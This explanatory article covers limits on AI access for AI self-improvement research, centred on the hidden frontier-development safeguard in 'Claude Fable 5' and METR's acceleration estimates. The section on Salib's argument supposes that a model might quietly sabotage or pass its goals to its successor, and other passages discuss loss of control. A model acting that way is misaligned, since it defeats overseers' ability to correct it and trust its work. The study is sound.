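# Restricting access to AI systems used for AI research: who decides, and whether the limits can be audited

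## What does it mean to restrict AI access for self-improvement research?

Restricting AI access for self-improvement research means limiting who may use the most capable AI models to build still more capable ones. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their models. Their own researchers use the same models, or stronger unreleased ones, to write code, monitor experiments and prepare the next generation. Some developers and officials want to limit this work because it could make AI development too fast for people to oversee. Critics respond that limiting customers widens the company's lead, because its own researchers can continue the work. The dispute became public in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a hidden measure that made it less helpful for building leading language models. Anthropic made the measure visible after protests.

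The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time. An unchanged model can lose that label when a better one comes out.

### How developers build a frontier model, and where models now help

A language model consists of weights, a vast set of numbers that determine how strongly each unit in a network affects the next. Training sets these weights in overlapping stages. Training a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts.

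Developers begin by gathering text and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful content, and putting the rest into a form that a model can learn from. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop for staff of leading AI companies, officials and academics, describes language models replacing human judges on a massive scale, including to filter training data.

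In pretraining, the next stage, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run the data through the model over weeks or months, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors until it has a broad base of knowledge. No single machine could do this, so engineers split the job across many, which is called distributed training. The software that divides the work, synchronises the chips and recovers from failures is a large engineering product in itself. Models help more with some parts of this work than others. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that its agents (models with tools that let them carry out a task over many steps) succeeded without human help in 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and 35% of assignments to launch one. More recently, models have also contributed to ideas. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central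 idea for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described working out some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, Codex, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

Post-training then makes the raw model more useful. Developers train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Reinforcement learning needs many practice tasks that can be scored. One employee of a frontier company told the workshop that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand of these tasks, far more than he could have made alone. Between rounds of post-training, developers run evaluations to test what the model can do and where it fails.

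Every stage depends on chips, and each type of chip needs its own software before a model will run on it. In an investor video transcribed by Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic said that Mythos, its strongest line of models, got Claude running on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human intervention. Earlier moves to a new chip had taken dozens of engineers months. Even on this kind of work, results are uneven. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday* (2026) reported that OpenAI credits one of its models with helping to cut the cost of serving users by 20%. But OpenAI's agents succeeded on their own in only 25% of assignments to write serving code.

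This sequence of stages is a simplification, because tasks like writing experiment code recur at every stage. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, therefore sorts the work by activity in *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Its six phases (decide, design, build, run, analyse, communicate) contain more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates it. At 2, AI speeds up parts of a task while a person directs the work. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. OpenAI used these phases to sort its own agents' output for its September report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of that output. People still set priorities and decided which systems to scale up, pause or release.

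### Ordinary assistance and recursive self-improvement

AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, from fixing a bug to running a whole project. Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. The idea dates to the 1960s, when the statistician I. J. Good expected that a machine smarter than people would set off an "intelligence explosion".

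Definitions of self-improvement vary. OpenAI uses the term for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, and by that definition it is already happening at every large developer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* uses a stricter definition, in which the gains from one cycle must add to the capacity for the next. A rising share of AI labour does not show this by itself. A company's people, agents and computers can together form a self-improvement loop, without any one program rewriting its own code.

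According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), progress becomes self-amplifying when the extra research productivity from a better model outweighs the growing difficulty of improving it again. Suppose a new model makes research 10% more productive, but the next gain of the same size is 15% harder to reach. The next round then takes about 5% longer than the last (1.15 ÷ 1.10), regardless of how much of the work AI did. If the difficulty rose by only 5%, the next round would be about 5% shorter (1.05 ÷ 1.10), and if the pattern held, each round would be shorter than the one before.

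No one can tell from a single request whether the self-improvement loop has started, because that depends on a whole research system over many months. Someone who asks a model for help with a data pipeline may work for a rival laboratory or may be finishing a master's thesis. Developers who want to slow the loop therefore restrict tasks that would contribute to it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the document that reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards at release, gives the examples of pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for distributed training and the design of AI chips.

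Many people doubt that there is a self-improvement loop to slow. Toner and colleagues found that some who watch researchers use AI tools see the early stages of Good's intelligence explosion, while others see something closer to the move from paper to spreadsheets. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and drew from their answers a three-stage path: tools that speed up researchers, systems that handle parts of a project under human direction, and systems that run complete research cycles. Epoch AI points out that an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because partial automation might already provide substantial help.

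### Ways to limit access

Developers and governments have seven main ways to limit access, and they act at different points.

- Contract terms control what a customer may lawfully do with a model. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, customers may not build competing products or train competing models with its services, and Anthropic may suspend those who do.
- Identity checks and trusted access control who gets in. Anthropic's customers must cooperate when it asks to verify who they are and how they use its models. Trusted access goes a step further and gives vetted users a less restricted version of a model, as Anthropic set out to do for biology.
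- Classifiers control which requests get a full-strength answer. A classifier is a separate automated system that labels a request or answer as allowed or restricted. The developer can then refuse a flagged request or use a fallback, which means passing the request to a less capable model.
- Silent degradation controls the quality of an answer. The developer deliberately weakens the model's help without telling the user, as Anthropic did in the first version of Fable 5.
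- Withholding a model controls whether the public gets it at all. Anthropic at first gave Claude Mythos 5, the sister model of Fable 5, only to vetted partners who defend critical software. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep models that can do AI research for themselves.
- Limits on internal use control the developer's own staff. In August 2026 OpenAI required its researchers to run its Astra model only in higher-security environments, after early signs that the model might have critical hacking abilities.
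- Government orders control the developer, and through it every customer at once. Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 stopped on 12 June 2026, three days after release, following a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive page for the system card.

A frontier-development safeguard is any technical measure that limits a model's help with building frontier models, including classifiers and silent degradation. Classifiers sometimes flag harmless requests, which are called false positives. Precision is the share of flagged requests that were flagged correctly. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that it had prioritized coverage to release Fable 5 sooner, and promised to work on precision afterwards.

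### Why released weights escape most of these limits

Most of these measures work only while the developer runs the model on its own computers. A company that hosts a model can monitor its use, slow or cut off an account, update the safeguards or retire the model. Toh and Jain (2026) explain in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that once the company publishes the weights, it loses all these powers over every downloaded copy. Anyone with a copy can also retrain it, build it into an agent and pass it on without the developer's knowledge.

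A classifier is a separate program, so copying a model's weights does not copy the classifier. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, have identical weights and differ only in the safeguards that Anthropic places around them. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, and that training is part of the weights, but removing it is cheap. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed it from a version of Meta's Llama 2 with less than $200 of computing. For frontier development, there may be little refusal training to remove, since the requests look like ordinary engineering.

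A developer can restrict access to a model by withholding its weights, and a government can order it not to release them, but neither can recall copies already downloaded. After release, licence terms still apply formally but do little in practice. Hardware remains a limit, because a person with a downloaded model still needs thousands of chips to pretrain a rival to the leading systems, whatever advice the model gives. The limits on controlling released models matter because the gap between open-weight models and the leading systems has narrowed considerably, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026).

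### Which tasks, which people, and who decides

Arguments about these limits often confuse three questions: which tasks to restrict, which people to restrict, and who decides. Anthropic's safeguard restricts tasks, so a request for help with large-scale pretraining can trigger it no matter who sends it. But Anthropic's reasons are mostly about people. The company wrote that it feared speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and that a classifier, unlike a contract, avoids helping the actors most willing to break its terms. Because the safeguard uses tasks as a proxy for people, it will also stop some people Anthropic wasn't worried about.

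Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whose remarks Willison reproduced, argued that if the aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier work, and everyone else should have access. Howard himself does not want to slow recursive self-improvement and would rather open it up. His proposal covers the same kind of work as Anthropic's safeguard but reverses who would be free to do it.

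Toh and Jain set out three candidates for who draws the line. Developers can classify their own systems, which is fast but lacks independent verification. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which carry authority but are slow and coarse. The third option, which they recommend, is for an independent body to certify each classification against published tests. Their plan sorts whole systems into tiers of access, so it has no obvious place for a measure that leaves a model open to the public but blocks a few kinds of work. Still, who decides is a separate question from the other two, since a critic can accept Anthropic's list of restricted tasks and object only that Anthropic wrote it.

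### What "auditable" means

A limit is auditable when an outsider can establish that it exists, that it does what the developer claims, and that the developer applies it evenly.

A developer can disclose that a restriction exists, and can also disclose when it affects a particular response. Anthropic disclosed the original Fable 5 safeguard in its system card, but a user who received a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard or the model had caused it. In the revised version, Anthropic's apps notify the user of a fallback, and software that calls the model directly receives a reason for the refusal.

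Outsiders cannot tell from a notice whether the safeguard does what the developer claims. Anthropic estimated that the original measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Checking this estimate requires traffic records that only the company holds. Outsiders can send test requests and count the refusals, but the results do not show how often the safeguard is wrongly triggered by other users' work.

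Evenness is harder still to check, because outsiders have the least evidence about it. It means that customers with the same request get the same treatment and that exceptions follow a stated rule. It also covers what the developer allows its own staff, since a limit on customers alone may be consistent and still leave internal use unrestricted. Toner and colleagues concluded that public evidence on the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from the companies. The usual proposal for filling that gap is an external audit, in which people outside the company examine its claims with agreed access to records or systems. Reading the rules is no substitute for an audit. For example, anyone can look up Anthropic's ban on training competing models, but only Anthropic knows which customers it has enforced the ban against.

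## How much does AI speed up AI research, and what danger are limits meant to reduce?

The case for limiting access rests on the claims that AI models already make AI research much faster and that this speed is dangerous. Most of the evidence for the first claim comes from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Estimates of the speed-up range from almost nothing to twelvefold, largely because they measure different things. A researcher who writes code several times faster may finish a project only slightly sooner, and a company whose projects all finish sooner may still have to wait for chips.

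### What agents do for OpenAI's researchers

In mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used a little over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. By October the median was $2,400, and the heaviest tenth of users each used about $23,000 or more. Agents worked 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per day, up from half a day, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an account of OpenAI's November report by the Russian technology site iXBT. More than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once. These figures show how heavily the staff rely on agents, but an agent that spends a night on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug.

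Success rates come closer to measuring useful work. For its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long a person would have needed for each task and whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out tasks whose outcome was unclear. In the company's November figures, the share of tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The rate depends heavily on the kind of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. According to iXBT, agents succeeded 72% of the time when answering technical questions but only 29% when building the environments used to train and test models.

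All these percentages depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. The rate rises without any better model if researchers have learned to hand over only what agents do well, and it understates progress if they now hand over harder work. OpenAI warned, as Infobae reported, that part of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks. Leaving out unclear outcomes probably also removes much open-ended research, where nobody knows at first whether a result is right. Some assignments that look complete also contain mistakes that take people substantial work to correct.

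Even a perfect success rate on delegated tasks would not measure how much faster the whole organisation moves. Suppose agents did 80% of the work instantly and people did the other 20% at their old speed. Research would go five times as fast, and further improvement in the 80% would not help. OpenAI expects a similar pattern, in which the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more and more of its researchers' effort and the supply of chips matters more as other obstacles shrink.

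The company also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. In a smaller poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a 2024 model. The answers leave little doubt that researchers want the tools, but the trades were hypothetical and nobody had to give anything up.

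### Lines of code, self-reports and experiments

Anthropic's best-known figure is that its engineers now produce eight times as much code per person as before. The company writes in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, since it doesn't account for the quality of the code. In July, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models and studies their risks, published an attempt to convert the figure into research output. The simplest version raises the gain in code to the power of the share of working time spent on coding. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If researchers spent a quarter of their time coding, the 2.8 falls to about 1.7. If they spent half their time coding but each new line is worth half an old one,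 it falls to 2.

Some of Anthropic's tests measure the quality of the work more directly. Tom's Hardware described one in which each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the speed in May 2025, and the unreleased Mythos Preview reached about 52 times the original speed by the following April. This kind of task suits models unusually well because they can try a change, time the result and try again. The results are weak evidence of how well a model can choose what to train. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic published its figures days after filing to go public, when it had a commercial reason to make its progress look fast.

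Staff estimates are the least reliable evidence. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's employees estimated speed-ups of up to twelvefold from the latest model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers very little weight because people had spent little effort on them and one person's gain does not carry over to the company. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had raised a similar complaint about an earlier survey, arguing that Anthropic should publish the question it asked and say how long people took to answer. A May survey by METR (2026) shows how much the wording matters. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but put the gain in the value of the work at only 1.4 to 2 times.

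Experiments avoid some of these problems by comparing work done with and without AI. In early 2025, METR (2026) found that open-source developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. In a later round, developers from the original group took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, but both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the developers and tasks that stood to benefit most had dropped out of the study. The participants were also working on open-source software, which differs from research at a leading AI company.

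### The pace of progress at Anthropic

The relevant measure of recursive self-improvement is how fast the models get better. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first outside attempt to measure this with extensive access to a developer's data. METR's researchers worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 key staff.

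The public part of their case rests on an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes the assessment at length, reports that Anthropic's scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The change is much harder to see in the released models alone. METR judged overall that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that new hires, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration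 but could not explain why it lasted.

Anthropic had given a lower estimate in its August Risk Report. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. It was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests had stopped registering improvement.

The two estimates are closer than they look because their baselines differ. METR compared Anthropic's current pace with its past pace, while Anthropic compared its current pace with its estimated pace without AI. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times the old one. AI would then multiply the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. At the top of METR's range, the same calculation gives 2.1.

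METR listed reasons why its figure could be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. The figure could also prove too low if automating more of the research speeds things up further. OpenAI's data suggest a smaller speedup. According to iXBT, OpenAI's internal version of the same kind of index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with 14 points a year since late 2024 in Epoch AI's own estimate. The comparison is rough because the periods overlap and the trackers differ, but it does not suggest a doubling.

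Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

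### What could go wrong

The most immediate worry is that AI research will move faster than the work of making AI safe. Rodriguez points out that the sooner each model arrives, the less time there is to verify that it is safe before it starts work on its successor. According to Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), a model with dangerous goals could then do much of the research itself, and in the worst case people could lose control of AI altogether. OpenAI wrote in September that it cannot assume safety work will keep up, and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called that same weekend for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Limiting customers' access reduces this danger only to the extent that their work speeds up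 the research.

Anthropic also worries that its own progress will help developers with weaker safeguards. Its February report describes three ways this could happen. Other companies might train their models on Claude's outputs, which is known as distillation and breaks Anthropic's terms. They might obtain its trade secrets or work out from its models how to improve their own. And Anthropic's commercial success might speed up the whole industry by attracting investment and encouraging chipmakers to build more. So even if Anthropic kept the direct risks of its own models low, it could still speed up other developers whose models pose similar risks.

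Anthropic said it isn't obvious whether faster AI development raises or lowers the overall risk. Speed leaves less time to study models that are advanced enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous, to refine safety practices, and to pass regulation. But it might also preserve the lead of democracies over authoritarian states. And it might mean that very advanced AI arrives while training methods are still relatively safe and chips are still scarce, which would limit how suddenly things could change. Anthropic concluded that these effects are hard to quantify but are still meaningful caveats to its finding that risks are low.

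None of the three routes involves a customer asking Claude to help write a rival's training software, which is what the June 2026 safeguard was meant to block. Anthropic had reason to think this was already happening, since, according to the February report, some other frontier developers were probably using Claude Opus 4.6. But the report's reasoning applies to anything that speeds up the industry, including Anthropic's own releases, so someone who accepts it has as much reason to want Anthropic to slow down as to want limits on its customers.

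A third danger is a sudden shift in power between countries. Anthropic's example is an authoritarian government whose lead in AI keeps compounding until it also leads in weapons and surveillance. The company says the stakes of this danger could be several times those of the others it tracks, though its staff have not agreed on its probability. Limits on customers could slow a foreign laboratory that depends on American models, but not one that steals the weights. Competition also makes it hard for any company to hold back on its own. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

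Power could also concentrate in a single company within a country. Anthropic's report mentions imbalances between groups of people within nations, which could include this, but it does not name AI companies as the likely winners. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that AI companies keep models more powerful than the ones they sell, and run them with vastly more computing power than any customer can use. Critics expect limits on customers to widen this lead.

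### What the developers' own thresholds trigger

The large developers have written frameworks that tie safety measures to capability thresholds. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model reaches the threshold for automated research when it can "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons, energy or AI itself. Rodriguez describes the threshold for AI research as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one.

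In February Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be well short of this, even though it could no longer use one of its tests to rule out that the model matched an entry-level researcher. The model scored 0.613 on that test, a suite of AI research tasks, just above the cutoff of 0.6. Anthropic instead relied partly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It wrote that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools around it. They noted that the model could not manage a vague, week-long task by itself.

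METR reviewed that section and found the evidence inadequate. The survey was small and had coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had considered only full automation, when research could speed up dramatically well before that point. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it accepted that the risk was very low because of its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a whole field. METR notes in a footnote to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the conclusion does not extend to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model.

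By autumn the main question was the one METR had said was missing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher commenting on several colleagues' investigation, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of where it stands against its policy.

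According to Rodriguez, if Anthropic has crossed the line, its own plan calls for making its models harder to steal and monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Neither measure limits what customers may ask, so the June safeguard did not follow from a crossed threshold. Anthropic held in both February and August that its models were still below the line, and its reason for the safeguard was closer to the worry about helping less careful developers.

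OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level, which requires tighter security, when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. In the poll where 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest model to such an engineer, they answered nearly the same question. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it can do AI research entirely by itself, or when it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards.

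The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. One covers models that have substantially accelerated AI development, and the other covers models that could fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a comparable cost. Both call for stronger protection of the weights. The company also reviews the safety argument for such models before releasing them or using them widely internally. That review could lead to limits on customers, but the framework does not prescribe any. At all three companies, the thresholds for AI research mainly concern theft and the developer's own work.

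### Doubts about an intelligence explosion

Many researchers accept that AI speeds up their work but doubt that the gains will compound. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff may have seen better evidence, or they may have absorbed their employers' optimism. Still, 20 of the 25 interviewees counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, just before METR's trend line for Anthropic turns upward, so the sceptics had not seen what is now the strongest evidence against their view.

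Informed forecasters have also been too cautious. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But it is also easy to overestimate. One extrapolation that Mowshowitz reproduces has Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that a trend observed over a short period will continue, and the strongest reason to expect it to break is that some resource will run short. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, since its view had changed several times as new information came in.

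Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, raises a different objection in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. People fear a smarter AI because nobody knows how to guarantee that it will share their goals. An AI that could build a smarter version of itself would face the same problem, since the new version might have different goals and push the old one aside. The AI would probably notice this, and would have good reason to hold off until it knew how to control its successor.

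The argument is most persuasive for an AI that acts alone and cares about its own future. At OpenAI and Anthropic, people decide to build the next model and agents carry out the tasks they are given, so AI can help improve AI without any model wanting it to. A model with no lasting goals would have nothing to protect, and a model with lasting goals could safely accept improvements that leave them unchanged, such as faster software or more chips. If Salib is right about models that do care about their future, some danger remains. A model that feared its successor might quietly do poor work on it or try to pass on its own goals, and a company that relied on that model for its research could find either hard to detect.

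## What happened when Anthropic limited Claude Fable 5?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a frontier-development safeguard. The next day it gave up the first version and promised to make the safeguard visible, and on 11 June it rewrote the system card. The restriction itself stayed in place. Anthropic later kept it on Fable 5.1, left it off Opus 5 and added it to Opus 5.5, with little public explanation.

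### The hidden measure

Fable 5 launched with new safeguards in four areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier language models. In the first three, a classifier passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. In a passage of the launch announcement quoted by the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Anthropic named only these three areas and wrote that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

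Anthropic described the fourth safeguard in the introduction to the 319-page system card. It has since replaced that passage, but Willison (2026) quoted the main part. Anthropic wrote that the safeguard would make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The safeguard would "not be visible to the user", and Fable 5 would "not fall back to a different model".

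All three methods change how a model behaves without replacing it. Prompt modification means editing the text that reaches the model, for example by adding an instruction that the user never sees. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that engineers add to the model's internal signals while it runs to push its output in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, often as an add-on that engineers can attach for only some requests. Anthropic gave these as examples, but did not say which of them it used, how much they weakened the answers, or how it identified the requests to limit.

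A customer would have received an ordinary-looking answer from Fable 5 and presumably paid the Fable 5 price, which was twice that of the Opus models.

Anthropic estimated that the measure would affect 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations, which suggests heavy interference for those few organisations. If every organisation sent the same amount of traffic, and all the affected traffic came from that 0.1%, the measure would affect at least 30% of what those organisations sent (0.03 ÷ 0.1). Companies that build language models probably use Claude far more than the average customer, which would lower the share. Anthropic did not say whether "traffic" meant requests or volume of text, and it made the estimate before the public had used the model.

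Some news reports said incorrectly that this first version switched requests to another model. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* described Fable 5 as quietly rerouting requests to a lesser model, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that the program would default to a less capable one. The difference matters to anyone who relied on the answers. A request sent to Opus 4.8 gets that model's full capability, and Anthropic has published how well it performs. The hidden measure instead deliberately weakened Fable 5's answers, and Anthropic published no measurement of how much.

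Engadget implied that researchers had noticed the model behaving oddly. Willison credits the blogger Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to the passage in Anthropic's system card, so the disclosure came from Anthropic itself.

### The reversal of 10 June

Objections spread within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported complaints from open-source researchers, from safety experts who usually side with Anthropic, and from a former employee who had co-led its effort to build an AI scientist. Some accused the company of protecting its lead. Others, including people who accepted the limit itself, objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: The System Card*, for example, Zvi Mowshowitz defended a visible restriction but called the hidden one a serious mistake. Lambert asked why Anthropic had not used a classifier to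 downgrade AI research requests, as it did in the other areas.

On Wednesday, Anthropic adopted that approach, telling reporters that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 starting that week. It also apologised: "We made the wrong tradeoff and we apologize for not getting the balance right."

Willison (2026) reproduced a post in which Anthropic's developer account explained why the company had hidden the measure. Anthropic wrote that visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust, which takes time. Someone who sees a refusal can reword the request until it goes through. The developer therefore has to catch many variations of it, and a classifier broad enough to do so also catches more harmless work. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker no such feedback. Anthropic said that hiding the measure had let it keep the measure narrow, release Fable 5 quickly and cause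 very few false positives.

The argument is coherent, but it applies equally to cybersecurity and biology, where attackers have at least as much reason to probe the safeguards and Anthropic still chose to make them visible. One likely difference is that Anthropic had been running classifiers for some time, mostly against more familiar kinds of misuse, while a safeguard against AI development was new. Even so, it promised a visible version within a day. Moving that quickly meant accepting less accuracy, and its spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

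Anthropic apologised for the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would have been much better to drop this category of refusals. On 11 June, Lambert added a note to his article saying that the change addressed one of his main concerns but did not repair the broken trust.

Anthropic gave a second justification that week. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that, according to a spokesperson, the United States and its allies led in advanced chips and in the software that gets full performance from them, and the safeguards kept Claude from eroding this lead, for instance by optimising chips that adversaries develop. This reason does not appear in the system card's explanation of the safeguard, before or after the rewrite. Anthropic wrote there about the pace of AI development and about rivals with weaker safeguards. The system card's reasoning could apply to a developer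 in an allied country, but the spokesperson's would not.

### What Anthropic rewrote in the system card

The revised Anthropic card opens with a changelog, whose 11 June entry covers the safeguard. Anthropic replaced the description in section 1.5, edited a risk analysis and changed the section on model welfare. A second round of corrections, on 25 June, did not concern the safeguard.

Anthropic also changed its description of the measure in ways that the changelog does not mention. It had written that the measure "will not affect the vast majority of coding work". It now writes that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". The new sentence is less certain, but it covers the people most likely to run into the safeguard. Almost any safeguard aimed at language-model development would spare most coding work, because most programmers do something else,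 whereas sparing most AI research is harder.

Anthropic also dropped its 0.03% traffic estimate from the rewritten section without giving a new one, and its later help pages and developer documentation don't give one either. The old figure was for a hidden measure with a narrow target, which no longer exists. It can't be assumed to apply to the current classifier, for which Anthropic expected more false positives.

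Anthropic's first version introduced the measure "in light of the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The rewritten section also no longer mentions this ability, but it keeps the company's other reasons.

The edit to the risk analysis shows a second purpose of the safeguard. Anthropic tracks the risk that Claude, working inside another large AI company, might undermine that company's research. It thinks this is unlikely, partly because its terms forbid other frontier developers from using its models this way, and partly because the safeguard gives them less reason to use Fable 5 for serious research. In June, Anthropic deleted a footnote from this analysis about the alignment of models running under the first version. The changelog does not reproduce the footnote, but it may have been needed because the first version altered the model's behaviour while it ran, so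 the model in use differed somewhat from the one Anthropic had tested.

The most unusual changes are in the section on model welfare, which concerns whether AI models might have experiences that matter morally. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the hidden measure led to apparent distress in deployed copies of Mythos 5 by making the model's reasoning fail repeatedly. It compared this to "answer thrashing", an earlier problem in which a model kept going back and forth between answers. Anthropic then tracked signs of distress in the model's output and internal activity, and found that the launched version caused no more apparent distress than not intervening.

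Anthropic also gave Claude models internal documents about the measure and interviewed them about it. Mythos 5 raised several concerns, and Anthropic considered the central ones resolved by the launch. It reports that Mythos 5 prefers the visible version but still expresses some concerns. It is unclear how much weight these answers deserve, since the same card describes Mythos 5 as unusually sceptical of its own self-reports. The engineering finding is easier to interpret. At least in the prototypes, weakening a model for selected requests disrupted its reasoning, rather than just making its answers slightly worse.

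In this section Anthropic calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", although elsewhere in the card it calls them safeguards for frontier LLM development. Critics could cite the first name as a sign that the purpose was commercial, but it is weak evidence on its own because it may only reflect the safeguards' contractual basis, which is Anthropic's ban on building competing models.

### How the revised safeguard treats a flagged request

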